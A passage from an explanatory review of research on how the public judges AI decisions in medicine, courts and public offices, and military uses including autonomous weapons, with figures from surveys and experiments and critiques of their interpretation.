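| Triage of a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted medical AI even when it was explicitly superior. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that all six averages are above 4, so participants preferred the better machine to the worse doctor. The original comparison showed that they favoured a better machine less strongly than they favoured an equally superior human.

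The two sides disagreed mostly about wording. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) said they had never claimed that people always reject AI. In their view, people count it as a drawback when the provider is a machine, but better performance or a lower price can outweigh it.

They also pointed to a conjoint experiment from the original paper, in which participants chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60). A feature's utility is how much it adds to or takes away from an option's appeal. Being automated had an average utility of −29.78, compared with 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. Participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52.23 for the provider's type. If these scores roughly followed a bell curve, more than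 a quarter of participants would have favoured the machine when accuracy and cost were equal.

### How much does a clinician add?

Bracic and colleagues ran a much larger conjoint experiment with 3,000 US adults between December 2024 and January 2025. Participants imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a medical facility, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI would give an initial diagnosis. Each participant saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. All the visits involved AI and cost the same, but six other features varied at random.

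| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in probability of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | no clinician | +18.4 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
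| AI trained on data representative of the US population | no information about the data | +11.9 |
| AI approved by the Food and Drug Administration | not approved | +11.1 |
| AI certified by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious hospital | not certified | +11.1 |
| AI certified by the local hospital | not certified | +7.8 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend no more than 1.5 points either side of these figures. The sixth feature, training data, had one more version, in which some visits used an AI trained on data that came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people. Participants liked this AI as much as one whose training data they knew nothing about.

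Participants had to choose one visit from each pair, so they chose half of the visits overall. An effect of 18.4 points therefore means that they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. But in half of the pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so participants couldn't choose between them on that basis. When only one visit had a clinician, these figures imply that participants chose it about 68% of the time.

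Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most. It did over the full range they tested, but that range starts with an AI that is worse than an ordinary doctor. Improving that AI to the level of a general practitioner accounts for 19.1 of the 32.5 points. Improving it further, to better than a specialist, adds only 13.4 points, which is less than a clinician adds. The earlier Longoni experiment varied accuracy by at most six percentage points, which probably helped make the provider's type the most important feature. We can't tell from either ranking what people care about most in general.

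The results also don't show that people would give up the clinician to get a better AI. If the effects can be added together, a visit with a clinician and an AI as good as a general practitioner scores 37.5 (18.4 + 19.1), slightly more than the 32.5 for a better-than-specialist AI with no clinician. The better-than-specialist AI alone would score higher than a clinician with a poor AI, which scores 18.4. But the effects may not be additive, since a clinician might matter less once the AI outperforms specialists. The published averages can't show whether this happens.

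Every visit used AI, so we also can't tell how many participants would have preferred a clinician working without it. The researchers didn't tell participants what the clinician would do in each visit. They used "clinician present" to stand for a human in the loop, but participants may have wanted somebody to answer questions or reassure them rather than check the diagnosis.

In a survey by Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, confidence in the clinician's ability was the strongest predictor of seeing automated healthcare decisions as fair. This is only a correlation, but trust in clinicians may affect how people see the machine, perhaps because they picture a competent doctor who will catch its mistakes.

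### Choosing a treatment

Few studies separate the choice of treatment from diagnosis. In the Longoni studies, participants were at least as willing to have the slightly better machine implant a pacemaker as to have it screen for skin cancer. The comparison is loose because they saw complication rates for the pacemaker and accuracy rates for the screening. With the pacemaker, they were also choosing who would carry out the treatment, not who would decide whether to have it.

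Surveys suggest that people want AI used in their care but don't want it in charge. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 64% of respondents thought healthcare should use AI and 12% disagreed. But 50% distrusted a computer to make medical decisions and 23% trusted one, and 71% wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether AI would make more errors than doctors, so doubts about accuracy are probably not the only reason they want a doctor in charge.

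### Allocating organs and deciding who is seen first

Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 UK adults for *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* and found that 69.2% considered the use of AI in liver allocation acceptable, even though giving a liver to one patient means that another has to wait and may die. A larger share, 84.3%, considered the use of AI in medicine in general acceptable.

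The researchers chose not to offer a human alternative because earlier studies had found that people generally prefer humans when they can compare. They acknowledge this may have made the answers more positive. Participants could also accept the use of AI without wanting it to make the final decision, and 87.2% said a transplant committee should be able to override it. So the survey shows support for AI under human supervision more clearly than for AI on its own.

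Transplant units already rely heavily on formulas to choose who receives an organ. They have ranked patients by a score based on three blood tests since the early 2000s, and the UK now uses a formula with 28 characteristics of the patient and donor. Participants who knew this may have seen AI as a small change.

Most participants expected AI to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than humans, but 73.3% thought it less likely to consider the nuances of individual cases, which resembles uniqueness neglect. The best predictor of finding AI unacceptable was the belief that it would dehumanize healthcare. Yet when participants divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision maker, they gave the most to accuracy and the least to empathy, which fits poorly with the theory that people want moral deciders to have feelings. They also thought much the same factors should count, such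 as urgency and the chance of survival, whether a committee or an AI applied them, so in this case at least, they didn't seem to want different moral rules for machines.

About one in ten respondents (10.5%) said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI helped to allocate them. Even a small fall in donations could lead to more deaths, but the survey doesn't show how many of these people would otherwise have donated.

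There is less evidence on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The Longoni participants chose a provider and did not judge whether a machine may put one patient ahead of another. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) explored the reasons for concern among 20 UK participants, most from minority or marginalized groups. The main example was DAISY, a triage system for emergency departments whose findings a practitioner can approve, change or reject. Participants worried about losing control over their care, feeling alienated, and facing discrimination. Having a practitioner approve the findings doesn't necessarily remove these worries, since patients still have to describe their symptoms to a machine.

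### Deciding for a patient who cannot speak

When a patient can no longer make decisions, a relative often has to say what the patient would have wanted. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, note that relatives are often wrong and find the task very stressful. A proposed patient preference predictor would use surveys to estimate what similar people want. Critics object that a prediction based on somebody's demographic group doesn't respect that person as an individual. This resembles the complaint about uniqueness neglect. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a language model trained on information about the particular patient.

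Such tools are still experimental. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction (2025)* describes an early version built with data from 1,811 Swiss people. According to Earp and colleagues, it was up to 70.6% accurate, which its developers consider at least as good as typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

Earlier research cited in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that patients strongly support the idea of a tool that predicts their preferences. The study itself interviewed 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for somebody else, and most of them liked the idea too. But they thought that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Those who would not use a predictor said they based decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Others feared that hospitals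 might use a predictor to deny expensive care, or that it might be biased against minorities.

A patient may therefore support a predictor because it would make her wishes count, while her son supports it as advice he can ignore. Both would say in a survey that they approve, but neither has accepted a machine as the decision maker. The predictor only estimates what the patient wants, and somebody still has to decide whether to act on that estimate.

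In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in workshops trained an AI to represent them in planning future care, and they mostly agreed with it. But they could correct the AI, which an incapacitated patient cannot do.

### What hypothetical choices leave out

Most of these participants were not deciding about an illness they had. The Longoni studies did include some real choices, but Insights@Questrom, a Boston University site, describes 200 of the participants as business students. *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* tested reactions to bad medical news, and it lists as a limitation that its volunteers were healthy and knew the examination wasn't real. These experiments don't show whether fear would make patients want a human doctor more or care only about which option is more accurate.

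Participants also knew how well the AI performed and who had certified it, but Bracic and colleagues note that hospitals seldom tell patients these things. The results therefore describe what people might choose if they had this information, for a condition with only moderate risk.

Patients may also face different options from those in the rash experiment, where a visit with a clinician cost no more than one without and participants read nothing about waiting times. For some patients, the alternative to a machine is a long wait or no specialist at all. Bracic and colleagues mention an AI tool that can diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a specialist, and they worry that a strong preference for clinicians will limit how far such tools can extend care. But someone who picks the clinician when both are available might still choose a machine's diagnosis today over a clinician's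 in three months.

Observing real choices would help least with patients who have lost the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues point out that those who die can't say whether the decision matched their wishes, and those who recover may no longer want what they wanted before.

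## How do people judge machine decisions in courts and public offices?

Courts and public offices often have to disappoint people, for example by refusing bail or a daycare place. Whether people accept such a decision depends partly on procedural fairness, meaning how fair they think the process was, whatever the result. According to research reviewed in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), people who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to accept its decision and recognize its authority, and people obey the law partly because they see it as fair.

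A procedure tends to seem fairer when people can give their side of the case and when the decision is openly justified. People value the chance to speak, known as voice, even when it has little influence on the outcome, because it signals respect. It isn't clear that a machine can provide either voice or justification. A program can transcribe what a defendant says, but the defendant may not feel that anyone has listened.

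### How large is the fairness gap?

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with samples chosen to resemble the US population. In the first, 1,710 people read about John Smith, who is denied one of three things: a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller has a fatal heart attack while Smith is robbing the bank. Either a human or an algorithm makes the decision, and the text describes both as highly competent.

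The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that he could work out how much each factor had counted. A hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words for it. Participants then said how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the procedure was fair. The average was 0.47 points lower for the algorithm. These are the averages for each case, as implied by the published regression (the gaps may be out by 0.01 because of rounding):

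| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap is much smaller than the 1.62 points out of 5 between CompNet and the parole committee. The questions differed, and people can think a machine's procedure is fairly decent but still believe a machine shouldn't be deciding. Participants here had also read that the algorithm performed very well.

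The gap looks larger for sentencing, which requires a moral assessment of the offender, than for the refund, which depends on whether a lens has a smudge. However, the differences between cases were not statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues stress how consistent the gap was. Their experiment was too small to settle whether the gap depends on the case, since the gap for sentencing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 points smaller to 0.65 points larger than the gap for the refund. *Algorithms in the court*, which looks at the automation of different parts of judging, describes earlier findings on perceived fairness as mixed, with some studies finding that the gap depends on the task.

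The second experiment used only the bail case and had 5,086 participants. This time the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points.

An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision scored about the same as a human judge who did neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". They say that these features reduce the gap between the human's and the algorithm's ratings, but this is true only if the algorithm has them and the human doesn't. A hearing raised the human judge's rating by 0.36 points and the algorithm's by 0.23, and the difference between these increases could be due to chance. If both hold hearings, the gap stays at least as wide as before.

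The comparison is less uneven than it sounds, because human judges don't always hold hearings, and hearings before a machine might be cheaper to provide. Offsetting could therefore work for small claims or benefit disputes that officials now settle on paper. It would help less where defendants already get a hearing before a human judge. Chen and colleagues warn that a government could use hearings that never change the outcome to make an unfair system look fair.

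### Why does the human seem fairer?

Participants in the bail experiment also estimated how often the decider was correct. They rated whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he'd had a good opportunity to make his case. Chen and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fairness gap each of these beliefs accounted for.

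| Belief about the decider | Share of the fairness gap |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Giving John a voice | 2.0% |

Accuracy and thoroughness together account for more than half of the gap, while being heard and understood account for about a seventh. If this is right, people prefer human judges mainly because they expect them to do the job better, and a machine with a convincing record could close the gap. This fits poorly with Bigman and Gray's idea that people want a moral decider with a full human mind. The belief on the list closest to that idea is that the judge understands John's perspective, and it accounts for only a small part of the gap.

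However, like Bigman and Gray's analysis, this one can't establish cause and effect. People who disliked the algorithm's procedure may have rated it less accurate for that reason. The analysis also leaves about 30% of the gap unexplained.

Voice matters to people, because the hearing raised participants' ratings. But it explains only a tiny share of their preference for the human. Participants had read whether John got a hearing, and this was equally likely with either decider, so they had little reason to think the human had given him more of a chance to speak.

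The finding about accuracy is more surprising, because participants had read that both the judge and the algorithm could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether a defendant would flee or offend again. They apparently believed this less readily about the algorithm. A court might persuade them with real figures for bail, since it can check whether the people it releases come back for trial. This would be much harder for sentencing, where there is no known correct number of years to check against.

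### Taking your own divorce to an algorithm

John Smith is a stranger to the people judging his case, but Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, asked Americans to imagine a case of their own. They and their spouse had agreed to divorce, and either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. The first experiment had 608 participants and the second had 1,214, with very similar results.

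In the second experiment, participants rated their trust in the human judge at 6.58 out of 9 and in the algorithm at 5.65. The trust score averaged ratings of how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge was. Participants' willingness to submit the case to the court was 8.30 out of 11 with the human judge and 5.36 with the algorithm. This gap was about twice as large as the gap in trust, relative to how much individual answers varied (*d* of 1.04 against 0.53). Participants were less willing to use the algorithm even though they expected it to be faster and cheaper.

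Yalcin and colleagues worry that algorithmic judges could discourage people from going to court to protect their rights. That may be true for some disputes, but a low score here doesn't mean that people would stay away. A couple who want to divorce generally need a court, and the question didn't specify any alternatives. The answers probably reflect how unwelcome an algorithmic judge would be more than what people would do if they had no other judge.

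The researchers also varied the type of divorce. In the simple version, the couple shared everything equally. Another version added technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, and a third added emotional ones, such as the partner's mental health problems. In both experiments, people trusted the algorithm less with the emotional case than with the simple one, while technical complications made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, both kinds of complication reduced trust in the human judge.

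This suggests that people see machines as better suited to technical problems than to emotional ones, but the effect was small. People were more willing to go before the human, and the type of divorce did not detectably change how much more willing they were. All three versions describe a couple who have agreed to separate, so the results provide little evidence about more bitter cases, such as a fight over custody.

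### Judges who use AI

In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) asked 1,800 Americans about a judge who relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone. Half of them read about bail and half about sentencing. The sample had equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants.

| Measure | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
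|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Score for words chosen to describe the decision | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

The judge lost a little support by consulting the tool and more by relying on it entirely. The first two rows probably understate how much people minded, because most of those questions were about judges in general, such as whether "judges are fair and impartial", and reading about one judge is unlikely to change anyone's view of the whole profession. The last row comes from a task in which participants picked words from a list to describe what they had read, gaining a point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and losing one for each negative word, such as "biased". The judge who relied entirely on AI scored far lower than the other two, and lower for sentencing (0.81) than for bail (2.08).

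On average, Black Americans trust the courts less than White Americans do, so they might welcome a tool that limits a judge's discretion. But they might also expect it to repeat the biases of past decisions. Fine and colleagues say in their summary that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did, but their detailed results for procedural justice don't really support this.

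| Decision and method | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, expertise alone | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Bail, expertise and AI | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Bail, AI alone | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.15 |
| Sentencing, expertise alone | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Sentencing, expertise and AI | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Sentencing, AI alone | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.21 |

Black participants rated judges slightly higher overall, but the effect of AI use on legitimacy didn't differ detectably between the three groups. All three gave almost the same ratings when the judge combined expertise with AI. When the judge relied entirely on AI, Black participants gave a noticeably higher rating than the other groups for sentencing, but the lowest rating for bail. Each figure comes from only about 100 people, and it's hard to think of a reason why Black participants would welcome AI for one decision but not the other.

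Participants who thought that judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves. Black and White participants differed more clearly in the strength of this link, which was stronger among Black participants. Fine and colleagues infer that a judge's endorsement could build public trust. It might, but the link could also arise because people who already trust AI assume that judges do too.

People who decide sentences themselves may care less whether advice comes from a human or an AI. In two experiments by Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), participants deciding on sentences showed no preference for deferring to a human judge's opinion over an AI's. Like the legal professionals in the Kennedy experiment, they kept control of the decision.

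### What changes when the penalty is yours

Locci and Massoni (2025) ran an economic experiment with real money at stake. Each group had four contributors, who started with 200 points each, and a fifth person who acted as a judge. Each point paid into a shared project earned every contributor half a point, so the group did best if everyone paid in everything, but each person did better by holding back. Contributors who paid in less than 200 points broke the rule and lost points as a penalty. They could choose whether a computer or the human judge punished them.

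In one version, the human and the computer both had to follow the same table of penalties. In another, there were two tables, and someone who had put in 100 points would lose 95 under the milder one or 150 under the harsher one. The computer picked a table at random, while the human could choose. In a third version, participants didn't see any table in advance.

Rule breakers preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be and had broken the rule by a lot. They may have expected a human, but not a computer, to be angry with them. Afterwards, they generally found human and computer penalties about equally fair, but a mild penalty seemed fairer when a human had chosen it over the harsher one, perhaps because people don't see a mild penalty as mercy when a computer picks it at random.

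In *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for deciding how to redistribute money. Worries about human bias didn't explain this preference. Yet participants viewed the decisions more favourably when humans made them. So people may choose a machine beforehand and still like a human's decision better once they see it.

Participants in the divorce experiments imagined their own case and still strongly preferred the human, which is evidence against the idea that people object to machines only when somebody else's case is at stake. As in the donation experiments, the choice of human is a more likely explanation for the difference between the two results. The divorce judge was an experienced professional, while the judge in the penalty game was another participant. The stakes in the penalty game were also tiny, since a 150-point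 penalty was worth about €5.55 and counted only if the researchers picked that round for payment.

People who are subject to a decision also have a reason to care about leniency as well as fairness. A defendant who expects a judge to be prejudiced or angry may prefer an algorithm, while one with a moving story may want a person to hear it. Victims could want the opposite in both cases. People reading about John Smith have no such interest, so their answers are a better guide to what the public sees as fair than to what defendants would choose.

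### Do individual reasons close the gap?

Giving reasons for decisions costs public offices less than holding hearings. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested whether giving reasons helps, in an experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. Their 4,250 participants were broadly representative of adults in Germany, and each read about three people waiting for an official decision. An Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne wanted to move to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother wanted a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance, and a business psychology graduate was applying for a master's degree in psychology.

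Some participants read a decision with a human signature, and others read one that said it was fully automated. The researchers also varied the reasons. In the daycare case, the mother received one of these letters:

- a refusal with no reasons
- a refusal saying that the office had followed the applicable regulations
- a refusal stating the general criteria, such as capacity and distance from home
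- a refusal that also said why she had been unsuccessful: the centres she had chosen had no places left
- a refusal that instead added what would have changed the result: she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away

Participants rated the fairness of both the result and the treatment on a 7-point scale, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. When a decision came with no reasons or only general ones, participants rated the human's decision about half a point fairer than the machine's. When it came with either kind of individual reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points.

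| Decision | Gap with no reasons | Gap when told why | Gap when told what would have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee placement | about 0.5 or more | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Daycare place | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| University admission | about 0.5 or more | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The remaining gaps are statistically significant only for daycare. Henning and Langenbach conclude that individual reasons effectively close the gap in the other two cases. That seems right for university admission, where almost no gap remains. The conclusion is too strong for refugee placement, because the remaining gap there is only a little smaller than the one for daycare, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

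Giving an individual reason why the person had been unsuccessful raised the official's fairness rating by about 0.8 points and the machine's by 1.2. People rated a machine that gave an individual reason roughly 0.6 points fairer than an official who gave none. German law nevertheless exempts some automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons.

This differs from the bail experiment, where an interpretable decision helped the human and the algorithm about equally. The difference is probably because Chen and colleagues told participants that John could work out how the decision was made but didn't tell them the reason, whereas the mother's letter gave it. Readers may assume that an official who signs a letter has looked at the file, but may need some evidence that a machine has considered the particular case. That would fit the role of thoroughness in the bail experiment and patients'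 fear that a machine will ignore what is unusual about them.

Merely mentioning "the applicable regulations" raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, even though this didn't explain why people had been refused. An agency could therefore make its decisions seem fairer without making them fairer or easier to challenge.

The reasons in this experiment were also unusually simple. A daycare centre either has a place or it doesn't, which few people would dispute. Some machine-learning systems combine so many factors that nobody can say which one caused a particular result. Henning and Langenbach also note that they didn't test decisions that require discretion. A letter telling a prisoner that he hasn't shown enough remorse would give him an individual reason, but he might well dispute it, perhaps more so if it came from a machine.

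## What military uses of AI do people accept?

Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a computer ordering a missile strike, but armed forces also use AI to read satellite images, plan routes and suggest targets to human commanders. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people about six military uses of AI, 1,000 each from China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US. On average, people accepted most of the uses and were least comfortable with a machine that attacks without human involvement.

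Three of the six uses are lethal, meaning that the AI helps to kill or does the killing itself, and three are not. Each group includes an AI that supplies information, one that recommends an action, and one that acts, in order of increasing automation. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The last column is the simple average of the nine national figures.

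| Use of AI | Type | UK | US | China | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | non-lethal, informs | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | non-lethal, recommends | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | non-lethal, acts | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | lethal, informs | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
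| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | lethal, recommends | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | lethal, acts | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

The British rating of the autonomous weapon was the only one of the 54 national averages below 4, the middle of the scale. Support was about 0.4 points lower for AI that carries out attacks than for AI that suggests them, but it hardly differed between the matching non-lethal uses. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that removing human oversight matters most when the AI uses lethal force.

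That is plausible, but the survey can't isolate the effect of human control, because each step also changes the task. Recommending an evacuation route protects people, while jamming communications is an attack. Also, only the description of the autonomous weapon mentions human involvement, which it rules out, so respondents had to guess whether a person was supervising the jamming drones. A cleaner test would describe one weapon and vary only whether a person has to approve each attack.

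The averages may also slightly overstate support, because people with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to rate none of the six uses. About 12% of respondents rated none, and most of them said they couldn't assess the uses.

The same survey asked how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The average ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet in eight of the nine countries, the average rating of a weapon that seems to break this rule was on the accepting side of the scale. Perhaps people make an exception for a defence system that fires at enemy forces on a battlefield, or don't picture anyone dying when they read about "units". In either case, agreement with the general principle doesn't reliably predict which weapons people will accept.

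### Who supports military AI?

The best predictor of support was believing that AI benefits society, for example by helping the economy grow or governments manage crises. Each extra point on the scale measuring this belief was associated with 0.45 more points of support across the six uses, after controlling for other attitudes, age, gender and education. Hawkish views, such as thinking that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests, were the next best predictor, at 0.17 points.

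Moral opposition to autonomous weapons barely predicted support for the six uses as a whole (−0.01), and only modestly predicted lower ratings of the autonomous weapon. People one standard deviation above average in moral opposition rated that weapon 0.17 points lower, while people equally far above average in seeing benefits rated it 0.74 points higher.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI shapes how people see its military uses. But their survey measured opinions about AI, not experience of it, and in the surveys by Horowitz and colleagues, familiarity with AI was linked to support for its uses except in weapons.

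Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their country needs a dangerous technology if its enemies will have it, or they may simply regard AI as powerful. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make scores on many of these scales rise together.

### Is the opposition a matter of principle?

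Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite polls. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, while 21% supported them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll.

These figures appear to show much more opposition than the nine-country survey. In China, for example, Ipsos' earlier poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found 60% opposed, but Chinese respondents in 2026 rated the autonomous weapon 4.98 out of 7. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also differed. The polls' questions were about lethal autonomous weapons in war generally, while the later survey described a defence system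 destroying enemy forces.

The argument over what polls on autonomous weapons mean began with a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed the weapons, nearly 40% strongly, and 53% supported the campaign for a ban. Common themes in opponents' written comments included humanity, moral conscience and civilians, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Few opponents seem to have been thinking of a robot uprising.

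Michael Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question but told some participants that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support for the weapons was higher in those groups, and he concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the "public conscience". This phrase has legal weight because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies.

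Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that Horowitz had asked people to consider military necessity but not civilian deaths or the long-term dehumanization of war. She thought their answers showed what they would accept as expedient rather than what they considered right.

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He wanted to know whether people would still oppose autonomous weapons after hearing the arguments politicians are likely to make. He also pointed out that someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, so a simple question can't show that people object to autonomy itself.

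Horowitz and Carpenter both have a point. Horowitz showed that opposition depends partly on context, but none of his scenarios described autonomous weapons as worse than the alternatives, so he tested mainly whether support could rise. The written answers to Carpenter's survey do show that many people had moral reasons, but a moral reason can still depend on the facts. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they might kill civilians could change her mind if they killed fewer civilians than the alternatives.

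### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) tested three possible reasons for the opposition. Its 999 American participants read about a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village and could use either a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot would choose what to hit, or an autonomous drone, whose program would choose. Participants said which drone they preferred.

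When they read nothing about how often either drone mistook civilians for insurgents, only 7% chose the autonomous one. The published odds ratios imply roughly these shares when participants did get figures:

| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures given | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
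| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

(The odds are the share choosing the autonomous drone divided by the share choosing the other. With no figures they were 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. The odds ratio for equal risk was 2.011, which gives odds of about 0.151 and a share of 0.151/1.151, or 13%.)

The small rise from 7% to 13% suggests that some people assume an autonomous drone makes more mistakes than a piloted one unless they hear otherwise. A separate group of 300 Americans who received no figures estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

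The jump to 61% shows that most people will accept an autonomous weapon if it is less likely to kill civilians, as in the side-by-side surgery test. But nearly everyone wanted the pilot when the risks were equal, and increasing the autonomous drone's advantage further had no detectable effect. About a third of participants preferred the pilot even when he was much more likely to hit civilians. They may object to autonomous weapons in principle, or may not have believed the figures.

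Some participants in the experiment's equal-risk condition also read that military officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This information made no detectable difference to how many people chose the autonomous drone. The comparison is close to the test of responsibility that the parole and surgery studies lacked.

In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were not detectably less likely to choose it. The test was limited because its promise of accountability covered the whole operation, so it may have reassured people about both drones. A promise that a named commander would answer for the program's mistakes might work better.

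The last reason was human dignity, the idea that a machine treats the people it kills as mere objects. A month later, 836 of the participants answered three questions about dignity, and those more concerned about it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But one of the questions was whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Anyone who agrees with that has more or less already rejected the autonomous drone, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

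When the researchers asked about dignity directly, 71% saw no difference between the two drones, but 41% thought being killed by the computer program was less ethical. Many people evidently have a moral objection that they wouldn't describe in terms of dignity. One participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

These participants were all American, and the targets were terrorists, which might have made the participants more permissive. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Mind over Metal*, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had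 no significant effect. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries, as it was for most uses in the nine-country survey.

### Moral objections that depend on results

In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) ask separately whether people hold a view as a moral conviction and whether that view is about the weapon itself or its results. The dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz tends to combine these questions by treating opposition as either moral or changeable. In Horowitz and Maxey's two American surveys, moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some views depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

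Their 2020 draft names the resulting types. A person with a "moral instinct" thinks a machine should never decide to kill, however good the technology becomes. A "moral outcome" person may feel just as strongly about civilian deaths but could come to support an autonomous weapon that prevents them. Someone focused on "operational outcomes" cares mainly about whether the weapon works. "Technology skeptics" distrust the technology but don't necessarily object on moral grounds.

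This explains the drone experiment better than a choice between principle and pragmatism does. Many of the people who switched to the autonomous drone may have done so for a moral reason. The roughly one-third who stayed with the pilot are the most likely to have a fixed objection, though some may just be skeptics.

### Judging the same strike

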